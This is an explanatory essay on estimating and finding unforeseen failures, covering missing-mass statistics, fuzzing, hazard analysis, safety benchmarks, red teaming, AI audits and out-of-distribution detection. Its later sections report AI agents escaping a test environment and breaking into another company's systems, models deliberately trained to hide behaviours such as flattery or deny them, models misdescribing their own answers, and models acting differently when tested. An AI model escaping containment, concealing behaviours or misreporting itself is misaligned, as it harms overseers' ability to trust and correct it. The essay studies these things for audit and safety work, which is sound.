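A test log contains some evidence about the conditions missing from it. If a fleet of cars keeps running into new kinds of situation, there are probably many more to come. Statisticians can use this evidence to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of event that a sample has not yet contained. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee (2023) of the car-parts supplier Bosch, proposes that companies estimate how much their engineers' models still leave out before deciding whether to release a car.

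### Counting what appeared once

The usual method is the Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of Good's codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If a sample contains n events, and f₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a test fleet logs 10,000 encounters with other road users and sorts them into kinds, such as "cyclist overtakes on the left". If 120 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

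Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention an interpretation that makes the formula intuitive. Each encounter in the log is compared with the other 9,999. It would have been new to someone who had seen only those others if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of the 120. The comparisons therefore give 120 surprises in 10,000 tries. Each encounter set aside this way stands in for the next one on the road, so the share of surprises estimates the chance that the next encounter will be a surprise.

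This calculation suits unknown unknowns because nobody has to list the missing kinds. The people keeping the log only need to recognise a new kind when it appears. Applied to a file of past accident causes, it would give a starting probability for the "something else" category on an investigator's list.

### What counts as a kind

The fleet's engineers could have sorted the same 10,000 encounters differently. The results might look like this.

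| How the engineers sort encounters | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By type of road user | 2 | 0.02% |
| By road user and manoeuvre | 120 | 1.2% |
| By road user, manoeuvre, weather and light | 900 | 9% |
| By exact camera image | 10,000 | 100% |

All four rows describe the same drives, and all four answers are correct, but they answer different questions. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a "case" may be a whole driving situation or a change to a small patch of an image, and that a rare case, even one the developers never saw, isn't necessarily difficult. A regulator who compares two companies' figures therefore learns little unless both sort encounters the same way.

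Ideally, the car would behave the same way throughout each category, but engineers can't draw such categories without knowing which differences affect the car's behavior. Suppose they put all road signs in one category, but signs of one particular size make the car brake. The estimate won't count a sign of that size as unseen, even if the car has never encountered one.

Someone also has to choose the categories before looking at the data. A company that chooses afterwards could put all 120 singletons, the kinds seen once, into a category called "miscellaneous" and report a missing mass of zero. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) uses a looser definition and studies the chance that a new event is similar to a kind seen exactly once, or any other given number of times. The worst-case error grows no faster than it does with ordinary categories, even if the groups of similar events overlap.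 But the proof assumes a fixed rule for what counts as similar, so someone still has to choose that rule before looking at the data.

### How accurate the estimate is

If the encounters are independent and the mix of traffic stays the same, the estimator is almost right on average. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite an earlier proof that its average error is at most 1/n. They also work out how far a single estimate is likely to stray. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, then for large samples

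(typical error)² ≈ (1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

If 50 kinds of situation appeared twice in the fleet's log, the typical error is about 0.15 percentage points, so the 1.2% estimate is fairly precise. For the least favourable mix of traffic, the typical error at this sample size is about 0.8 points. A different formula could not reduce that worst-case error by much, because Rajaraman and colleagues show that no method can get it below about 0.5 points.

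A guarantee with a stated confidence level is weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a result by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, this margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the missing mass is guaranteed only to be below 6.3%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 encounters. The margin matters most when a log has no singletons, because the estimate is then zero. A zero estimate does not show that unseen situations are impossible, just as a test without failures does not show, under the zero-failure rule, that a system can never fail.

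### What no method can do

All these margins are in percentage points, and safety targets are often far below 1%. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of one in 10,000 is off by about 0.01 points but is 100 times too high. A regulator would prefer relative accuracy, such as an estimate within 10% of the true value, however small that value is.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can achieve this for every distribution, however large the sample. They describe a world in which the rare kinds of event come in pairs, each pair half as likely as the one before. Within a pair, one kind is three times as likely as the other, but which one varies from pair to pair.

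Suppose a sample contains all the more common kinds and one member of a certain pair, but nothing rarer. Let u be the total probability of that pair. The rarer pairs also have a total probability of u. If the missing member is the likelier one, the missing mass is u + 0.75u = 1.75u. If it is the less likely one, the missing mass is 1.25u. The same sample can occur in either case, and any method gives the same answer for the same sample, so in one of the two cases its answer will be wrong by at least a sixth of the true value. Such samples have a probability of at least one in 5,000 at a series of sample sizes that keeps doubling, so collecting more data doesn't remove the problem.

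The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that large errors are common. Few regulators would worry about a tiny chance of being wrong by a sixth. Mossel and Ohannessian chose their numbers to make the proof work and didn't try to find the worst case. The guarantees in percentage points still hold.

Relative accuracy is possible for some families of distributions. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) show in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* that the Good-Turing estimator achieves it when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a great many rare kinds together have a substantial probability. Another method works if each kind is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, even if the factor is initially unknown. Both methods require an assumption about kinds too rare to have appeared, and the sample alone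 can't justify it.

Driving may well have a heavy tail, which would make the missing mass easier to estimate but harder to reduce. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail of triggering events, discovering enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost too much. For example, suppose the likelihood of each kind of encounter falls with the square of its rank, so that the hundredth most common kind is 100 times as likely as the thousandth. The missing mass then shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, and reducing it from 1.2% to 0.12% would take a million encounters instead of 10,000.

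With a lighter tail, singletons eventually become scarce and the estimate becomes sensitive to each one. If a log of 10 million encounters has only two singletons, the estimate is two in 10 million, and one more singleton would raise it by half. The estimate may therefore be least reliable when the car seems nearly ready.

### Undiscovered bugs

Software testers have used the estimator more than car makers have. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme compares this to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, in which each input is a captured insect and its path through the code is its species. A crash counts as a new species even on a familiar path. The chance that the next input causes the first crash therefore can't be higher than the chance that it belongs to a new species, and the Good-Turing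 estimator estimates that second chance.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many web browsers use. It caused no crashes.

| Time | Inputs | Paths taken once | Estimated chance that the next input is new | Time since last new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 18 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 31 seconds |

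A tester who judged by the time since the last new path would have thought discoveries were speeding up, although they had become about nine times rarer. The estimate is much steadier because it uses the whole record. It covers only the inputs this fuzzer can generate and the errors the tester's tools can detect, so it might leave out a bug that silently corrupts a picture.

Later work found that these estimates can be too high or too low. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new paths and generate variations of them, so the chance of reaching a particular bug rises during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk in this case, so a tester who relies on them may stop a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators that account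 for the rising chance.

The opposite error occurs when one input covers many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The ordinary estimator divides this number by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the inputs that cover at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the ordinary estimator's.

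Traffic logs can have both problems. One drive through a snowstorm might add 40 new kinds of encounter that are hardly independent of each other. Lee and Böhme's remedy would be to count drives. If the 120 singletons came from 30 of the fleet's 500 drives, the next drive has about a 6% chance of including something new. A company that sends its cars back to where they last recorded something unusual also has the fuzzer's problem, because its findings change where it samples.

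### The "blind-spot mass" study

A model may also do badly in situations that appeared only once or twice in its training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the missing mass to include rarely sampled situations. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all situations, which the paper calls states, with fewer than a chosen number of examples. When that number is one, the blind-spot mass is the ordinary missing mass.

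They tested the idea on three small datasets. Two came from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. The researchers collected 1,674 short recordings for one of these and took 1,533 recordings of two people from a public dataset for the other. The third covered 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. At a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for both their own sensor data and the hospital data. They conclude that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

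The figures don't support such a broad conclusion. In the hospital data, 94.9% means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. The other 14 admissions had at most two main diagnoses between them. There are thousands of diagnosis codes, so almost any sample of 275 admissions would give a high percentage, and a sample of 275,000 would give a much lower one.

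The sensor result depends on how finely the activities are categorized. Pal and colleagues report the number of recordings for five activities in their own dataset. Each has at least 122, so none would count as thinly sampled at a threshold of five. The figure reached 94.9% only after the researchers subdivided the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, and they don't say how many subdivisions they made. In the public dataset, similar refinements increased the number of states from 14 to 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The agreement between the sensor and hospital figures is therefore probably a coincidence of sample sizes and categories.

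A further weakness is that the study is described as using a Good-Turing method but calculates its results from plug-in probabilities, which are each state's share of the sample. A state that never appeared has a share of zero, so at a threshold of one the blind-spot mass is always zero. At a threshold of five, using plug-in probabilities makes much less difference. A Good-Turing calculation would also count admissions whose main diagnosis appeared exactly five times, but there can be at most five such admissions, so the hospital figure would rise to 96.7% at most.

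A high blind-spot mass also doesn't mean a model performs badly. Pal and colleagues point out that overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy in well-sampled and thinly sampled states, weighted by their probabilities. If 95% of the probability is in thinly sampled states, a model that is right 90% of the time overall must be right at least 89% of the time in those states. Models can often handle a rarely seen state because it resembles others. The measure is more useful for deciding where to collect data, since it shows which states have few examples.

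### Severity and change

The missing-mass estimate does not account for how serious the unseen situations are. Two fleets may both have a missing mass of 1.2%, even though one has missed unusual paint colours and the other has missed children running out from behind parked vans. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each state by its consequences, with a fall counting five times as much as walking. But people have to set these weights, and they can't set one for a state they have never thought of.

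*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) shows that if regulators name a dangerous feature in advance, statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting an unseen kind of situation that has it. If 15 of the fleet's 120 singletons involved a person on foot, the chance that the next encounter is a new kind involving a person on foot is about 0.15%. Like a count of false braking, this estimate works for familiar harms with unforeseen causes, but not for harms that nobody has thought of.

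Like the zero-failure rule, the estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the traffic in the log. If a hire company puts 5,000 electric scooters on the streets the day after the log closes, the log's 120 singletons still give an estimate of 1.2%, although many more encounters will be new. Regulators can detect such a change afterwards by comparing the estimate with later encounters. The next 10,000 encounters should add no more than about 120 new kinds. If they add 400, either the traffic has changed or the original log was a poor sample of it.

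## Can examiners find failures that are on nobody's list?

A car maker can use the missing mass to estimate how often its cars will meet something new, but not what the new thing will be or whether the cars will handle it. To learn that before release, someone has to look for failures. Nobody can look everywhere, so every search method relies on assumptions about where failures are likely, and tends to miss those that don't fit its assumptions.

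### Confident errors

Machine-learning researchers often use "unknown unknown" in a narrower sense than safety engineers do. A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and researchers call an input a known unknown if the score is low. An unknown unknown is an input on which the classifier is confident but wrong, as Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains.

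"Confident error" is a clearer name, because a model can be confidently wrong in a way that its engineers already know about.

Confident errors are hard to catch because companies tend to have people check only the answers a model is unsure of. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game for finding these errors. Its example is a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page the classifier had passed as harmless.

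The researchers instead paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. In the first version of the game, players waited up to a few hours for human judges to confirm each error, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The next version showed players the classifier's label immediately, but they sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, which are much easier to find. The researchers made finding hateful pages a separate task. They also tied the bonus, which was up to 50 cents a page, to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

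The hate-speech classifier misjudged 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% in an ordinary check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. The comparison favours the players, who saw the classifier's verdict before submitting and could drop any page it got right. The type of error is better evidence, because in a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while the ordinary check found mostly near misses.

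Attenberg and colleagues also trained new models on each set of finds. A model trained on the players' pages did well on other pages from players, so the players' finds followed patterns. It did badly on the errors from the ordinary check, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the players' pages. A company that used only one of the two methods would therefore have missed much of what the other found. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a later challenge, held in 2020, that also rewarded people for finding errors, in this case photographs that leading image classifiers got wrong.

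### Searching a stock of inputs

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, had an algorithm do most of the searching and asked people only to label the examples it selected. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The classifier could tell them apart by colour alone, so it was liable to call a white dog a cat with high confidence.

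The search starts with the test images that the classifier labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65. This is a low bar, since a coin toss would score 0.5. The algorithm sorts these images into groups, each with a short description based on features such as patches of colour. To form each group, it picks the description that covers the most ungrouped images relative to a penalty. The penalty is lower if the images in the group resemble each other, have similar confidence scores and differ from the images in other groups.

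The next step treats the groups as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must decide how many coins to spend on trying them all and how many on the best one so far. Here each group is a machine, a coin is a request for a person to label one image, and a payout is a confident error. The algorithm takes one image from each group, then keeps choosing the group with the highest value of

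share of errors so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of images labelled in total and n the number from that group. The second term is large for groups that the algorithm has hardly tried. Suppose people have labelled 20 images.

| Group | Labelled | Errors | Share of errors | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cats | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| White dogs | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
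| Brown dogs | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 2.23 |

The white dogs have a higher share of errors, but the next image comes from the brown dogs because two images are too few to judge them by. This version leaves out the cost of labelling and an adjustment that Lakkaraju and colleagues made for changes within a group. As the algorithm uses up a group's images, the group changes and older results become a worse guide.

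When a fifth of the images could be labeled, the method came closer to an ideal search than random sampling did. It also beat methods that chose the images with the lowest confidence scores or those least like the training data. In the dog and cat experiment, it rarely chose white cats and repeatedly chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that errors cluster together and that the available features can describe the clusters. If either assumption fails, the algorithm does no better than blind search. In three of their four datasets, they created the blind spot themselves by removing particular groups from the training data, which made clustering likely. The fourth was a more natural test, in which a model trained on electronics reviews had to judge book reviews. In every case, the algorithm could find only errors that were already in its stock of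 test inputs, so it can't find a failure on white dogs if the stock has no photographs of them.

The bandit also receives the same reward for the twentieth example of an error as for the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that on similar images, the first few errors the bandit found were mostly striped cats near a cage. They proposed a reward based on how many of the test inputs resemble at least one error already found. A near-duplicate then adds almost nothing to the reward, which steers the search toward other kinds of error. This suits a regulator better, because one example from each of five blind spots is more useful than five from the same one. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combines algorithms with crowdsourcing by giving workers simple rules that approximate how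 a model reaches its confident answers.

Someone still has to work out what a group of errors has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can do this, using naturally occurring errors from a model that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen computing students looked at groups of 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

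| How the photographs were chosen | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot algorithm | 49% |
| Domino algorithm | 73% |

Of the hypotheses that the researchers could check, 51% were correct, and only Domino was clearly better than showing random errors. Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms are designed to pick out errors. A student might see 20 photographs of giraffes behind fences, most of which the model got wrong, even though it finds giraffes behind fences well in the rest of the data. An examiner who reports such a pattern without testing it on new photographs may lead the developer to try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

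### Hazard analysis and scenario search for vehicles

Vehicle engineers can start looking for failures before there is a trained model to test. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car getting too close to a person. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the system, showing the commands each controller can give and the information it receives. For the Uber car in Tempe, the controllers would include the driving software, Volvo's own emergency braking, the operator in the seat and the managers who set the rules for testing.

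The analysts then ask four standard questions about each command. For the command to brake, the answers might be as follows.

| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The car doesn't brake for a person in its path |
| Something gives it when it shouldn't | The car brakes for a road sign with traffic close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car waits one second before it brakes |
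| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes when a parked van briefly hides the person |

Finally, they ask how each of these could happen. For instance, the controller may have a wrong picture of its surroundings, or two controllers may give conflicting commands.

STPA is useful against unforeseen causes because its questions don't depend on a part breaking or on anyone having seen the failure before. An analyst could write "the car doesn't brake for a person in its path" without knowing that the software would keep changing its label for a woman with a bicycle. The diagram would also show that nothing else was left to brake automatically once Uber had switched off Volvo's system. But such a table is easy to fill in after a crash, and a team working in 2017 might have written a different one.

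The method assumes that analysts have named every important loss and drawn every controller that matters, but a harm nobody has thought of won't be among the losses. The final step is also weaker for a trained network, because analysts can name a mistake without being able to tell when it will happen.

Automated scenario search looks for the conditions under which a system fails. Engineers describe a traffic situation by a set of parameters, and a program searches for values that make a simulated car fail. Suppose another car cuts in front, and the engineers vary its speed, its distance, the angle of the sun and three other things. With five values for each of the six parameters, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of values from different parameters in only 25 tests. Those tests will expose any failure that depends on two of the parameters, such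 as a low sun and a short distance. But any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 25 tests can include at most a fifth of them.

Other programs measure how close each simulated drive came to a collision, then change the parameters to bring the cars closer in the next one. This finds failures quickly if danger builds up gradually but, like near-miss statistics, it helps little with failures that give no warning.

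Both kinds of search can find some of the unknown hazardous scenarios that developers are meant to reduce under ISO 21448. But as with any simulation, they can't vary anything the engineers left out. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a method that combines combinatorial testing with sampling of parameter values, and lists dependence on expert knowledge as one of the method's difficulties. A search, like a road test, also records only the kinds of failure that someone has set it up to detect.

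### What safety benchmarks test

A short list of parameters can't describe a language model's inputs, because a user can type anything. Developers usually test the model's safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and sorted them by the Rumsfeld matrix.

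| Category | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Fixed prompts that tend to draw out toxic language |
| Known unknowns | 33 | Programs that look for new ways around a model's refusals |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | Tests for distribution shift, which researchers have long studied but seldom treat as a safety problem |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | Simulations in which several models interact, to see what emerges |

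81% of the benchmarks test for risks that people already understand, and 1% look for risks nobody has foreseen. The reviewers also found that 89% use fixed data, which can include only what the people who wrote it thought of.

The exact counts depend on judgment, and Yu and colleagues call them "indicative trends". The whole team helped develop the coding rules. Two members tried the rules on ten items and compared their labels, and the team revised the rules before dividing up the full set. A second member then checked each label and settled any disagreement with the first labeler by discussion. This is less strict than having two people label every item independently.

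The way the reviewers built the sample also doesn't guarantee that each kind of benchmark appears in the right proportion. They added benchmarks until new batches stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it may not show how common each kind is. The main finding is still fairly safe, because known knowns would make up 71% of the total even if the reviewers had wrongly put 20 benchmarks in that category.

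The smallest category is the hardest to interpret. One of its two entries used language models to write new tests and found unexpected behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear. Researchers now test for that routinely, so a similar benchmark written today would count as a known known. A benchmark also needs a scoring rule, which is hard to write for a failure nobody has imagined. Benchmarks for unknown unknowns are therefore scarce partly because of how benchmarks work, and a regulator who wants to find such failures also needs other methods.

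### Red teams and open-ended audits

Red teaming is an attempt by people or programs to make a system fail. Players of Beat the Machine did a simple form of it. Red teams often start with a named harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, and look for a prompt that produces it. These teams may discover a trick that nobody knew about, but they know in advance what a failure looks like.

Some newer programs are less restricted in the types of failure they can find. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write questions for another, and decides where to look next with a formula much like the bandit's. Sometimes the program asks for a question on a topic unlike those it has already covered, and otherwise it makes small changes to an earlier question to see how far a weakness extends. It then groups the mistakes by how the tested model went wrong, and compares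 them with similar questions that the model got right. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) proposes a related method, in which a program writes a definition of each new type of mistake that a chatbot makes and adds it to the list of known types.

ProbeLLM made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash give a wrong answer between 38% and 54% of the time, depending on the set of starting questions. Because the program was looking for mistakes, these figures don't estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues also use only questions with answers that a program can verify, so the method can find a weakness in arithmetic that nobody had listed, but not a tendency to flatter users.

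In an open-ended audit, the auditors get access to a model and try to find out what is wrong with it, without anyone telling them what to look for. They can't rely on asking the model. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school maths problem, then the same problem with a misleading statement added. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. When they asked each model whether the statement would change its answer, both replied that it would not.

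To measure how well audits work, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 of them by training copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others invent citations about AI safety or favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. The researchers trained in each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

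The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
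|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A tool that supplies the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

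The most useful tools generated many varied prompts automatically. The agent gained nothing from simpler versions that required it to come up with the prompts itself, and it never used the simple text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the audits where that tool was available. Extra evidence could also mislead the agent. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false reports.

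Some behaviours, such as flattery, were easy to find because they appeared in ordinary conversation. Others appeared only in particular settings. One group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely noticed this through chat alone. When the agent used a tool that has the model write the user's side of the conversation, some of these models wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits.

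The agent's success rate depended as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on the tools. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. No tool raised the agent's success rate on the hardest type by more than about two percentage points. A regulator therefore can't assume that a success rate from one set of models holds for another.

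### Planted and natural flaws

Planting flaws is the only direct way to measure how often auditors miss them, because researchers then know what there is to find. With natural flaws, researchers can check whether a reported problem is real, as Johnson and colleagues did, but they can't count the problems that nobody reported. An auditor that can't find planted flaws probably can't find subtle natural ones either.

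Success with planted flaws is weaker evidence. The AuditBench agent knows that there is something to find, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and someone has to investigate each false alarm. Most of the planted behaviours are also kinds that AI safety researchers already worry about, so an agent that guesses the field's usual concerns will sometimes be right. Its success shows that it can recognise a known type of flaw in a new model, which is useful, but not that it can notice a type nobody has described.

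The way the researchers put the flaws in may also make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas natural flaws may be more spread out. They also left the original model's quirks in place, so an agent might report a real problem and have it marked as wrong. Checking the answers marked wrong would be one way to learn whether the agent finds natural flaws.

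Natural failures may arise from many agents acting together rather than from one model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board, and that most of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI called the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". An auditor who questioned one of these agents in a chat window would probably have learned little about what hundreds of them would do together. As with drug interactions, examiners have to test the combination, which they can do only if someone has thought of it.

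The evidence so far shows that automated auditors can find some flaws nobody has described to them. They will probably improve, since the AuditBench agent was far from the strongest model available by late 2026. But there is no good estimate of the share of natural flaws they miss.

### Blind spots that searchers share

Searchers often make the same assumptions as the people who built the system. They may have studied the same subjects and read the same papers, and an AI auditor may have learned from much of the same text as the model it examines. The Petri results in AuditBench show how starting assumptions can narrow a search. Petri began from 106 standard instructions, most of them about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents spent their questions on ideas taken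 from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Some models withheld information from users who might harm animals. Agents with chat alone identified this in 60 of 64 audits, but agents with the summaries identified it in only 37. The summaries did help agents identify a different behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 audits instead of 17.

Shared assumptions also undermine an otherwise good way to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it found half of all the flaws, which would make 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many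 turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If the teams think alike, they will find many of the same flaws and miss many of the same ones. With 14 flaws on both lists instead of ten, the estimated total falls to about 21, which is also the number the teams have found between them. Almost no flaws then seem to be left to find, but the teams may only have looked in the same places.

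Smithson's advice to spend time with people who know different things also applies to choosing searchers. Yu and colleagues recommend involving the communities that a system affects, who may recognise harms that its designers don't. Using several searchers can help even when their training is similar. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues were all taking computing degrees, but when three of them looked at the same photographs chosen by an algorithm, all three gave the same explanation only a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that a team could discuss the competing explanations, and an examiner could then test each one on new data.

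A more varied group of searchers can still miss failures, because a model may behave differently when people are testing it. Training that penalises only the misbehaviour they detect can also make undetected misbehaviour more likely.

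## Can a system tell when it is in a situation it was not built for?

A failure that every search missed may still do no harm if the system detects trouble in time and hands over control or stops. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike those a model was trained on. They are attractive against unknown unknowns because they don't require a list of hazards. However, they have to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and the obvious measure, the model's own confidence, works badly.

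### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the scores into confidence levels that add up to 100%. For a classifier that knows only cats and dogs, with raw scores c and d,

confidence in "dog" = eᵈ / (eᶜ + eᵈ)

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature separating the two animals, such as a long nose.

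| Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 1 | 5 | 98% |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | 2 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Aeroplane with a long nose | −3 | 1 | 98% |

Any threshold that rejected the aeroplane would also reject both dogs. Softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 4 for both the aeroplane and the clear photograph. The classifier also has no option for "neither".

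A network can become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied this in a common type of network made of linear pieces. Far enough from the data, the gap between the network's scores for two possible answers generally grows in proportion to the distance. If there are only two answers, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. Hein and colleagues also found a way to train networks to be less confident far from their training data, but an unfamiliar input may be quite close to that data.

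### Four families of detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm if it crosses a threshold. They differ in what they measure.

| Family | Rule for raising an alarm | How an unfamiliar input can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The highest confidence, or a related score, is too low | It has a feature that separates the known classes |
| Distance | The input's features are too far from those of every known class | The network never learned the features that make it different |
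| Density | A statistical model of the training data gives the input too low a probability density | The model gives it a high density anyway |
| Disagreement | Several separately trained models give answers that differ too much | All the models make the same mistake |

The energy score, ln(eᶜ + eᵈ), is a related confidence score that also depends on how large the raw scores are. It is 5.0 for the clear dog, 3.0 for the blurred one and 1.0 for the aeroplane, so flagging scores below 2 would catch only the aeroplane. But training does not ensure that an aeroplane gets low raw scores.

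"Features" here usually means the numbers in the network's last layer before its answer. A common distance method takes the smallest value, over all the known classes, of

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the input's list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features vary together in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested this method on dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. A random dog looked less familiar than a random training-type image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

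Even an accurate density model can fail to separate novel inputs from familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a rule based on density treats them alike, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be novel. Disagreement between models becomes a weaker sign of novelty as training data grows, because the models then agree more, even on kinds of input that none of them was trained on.

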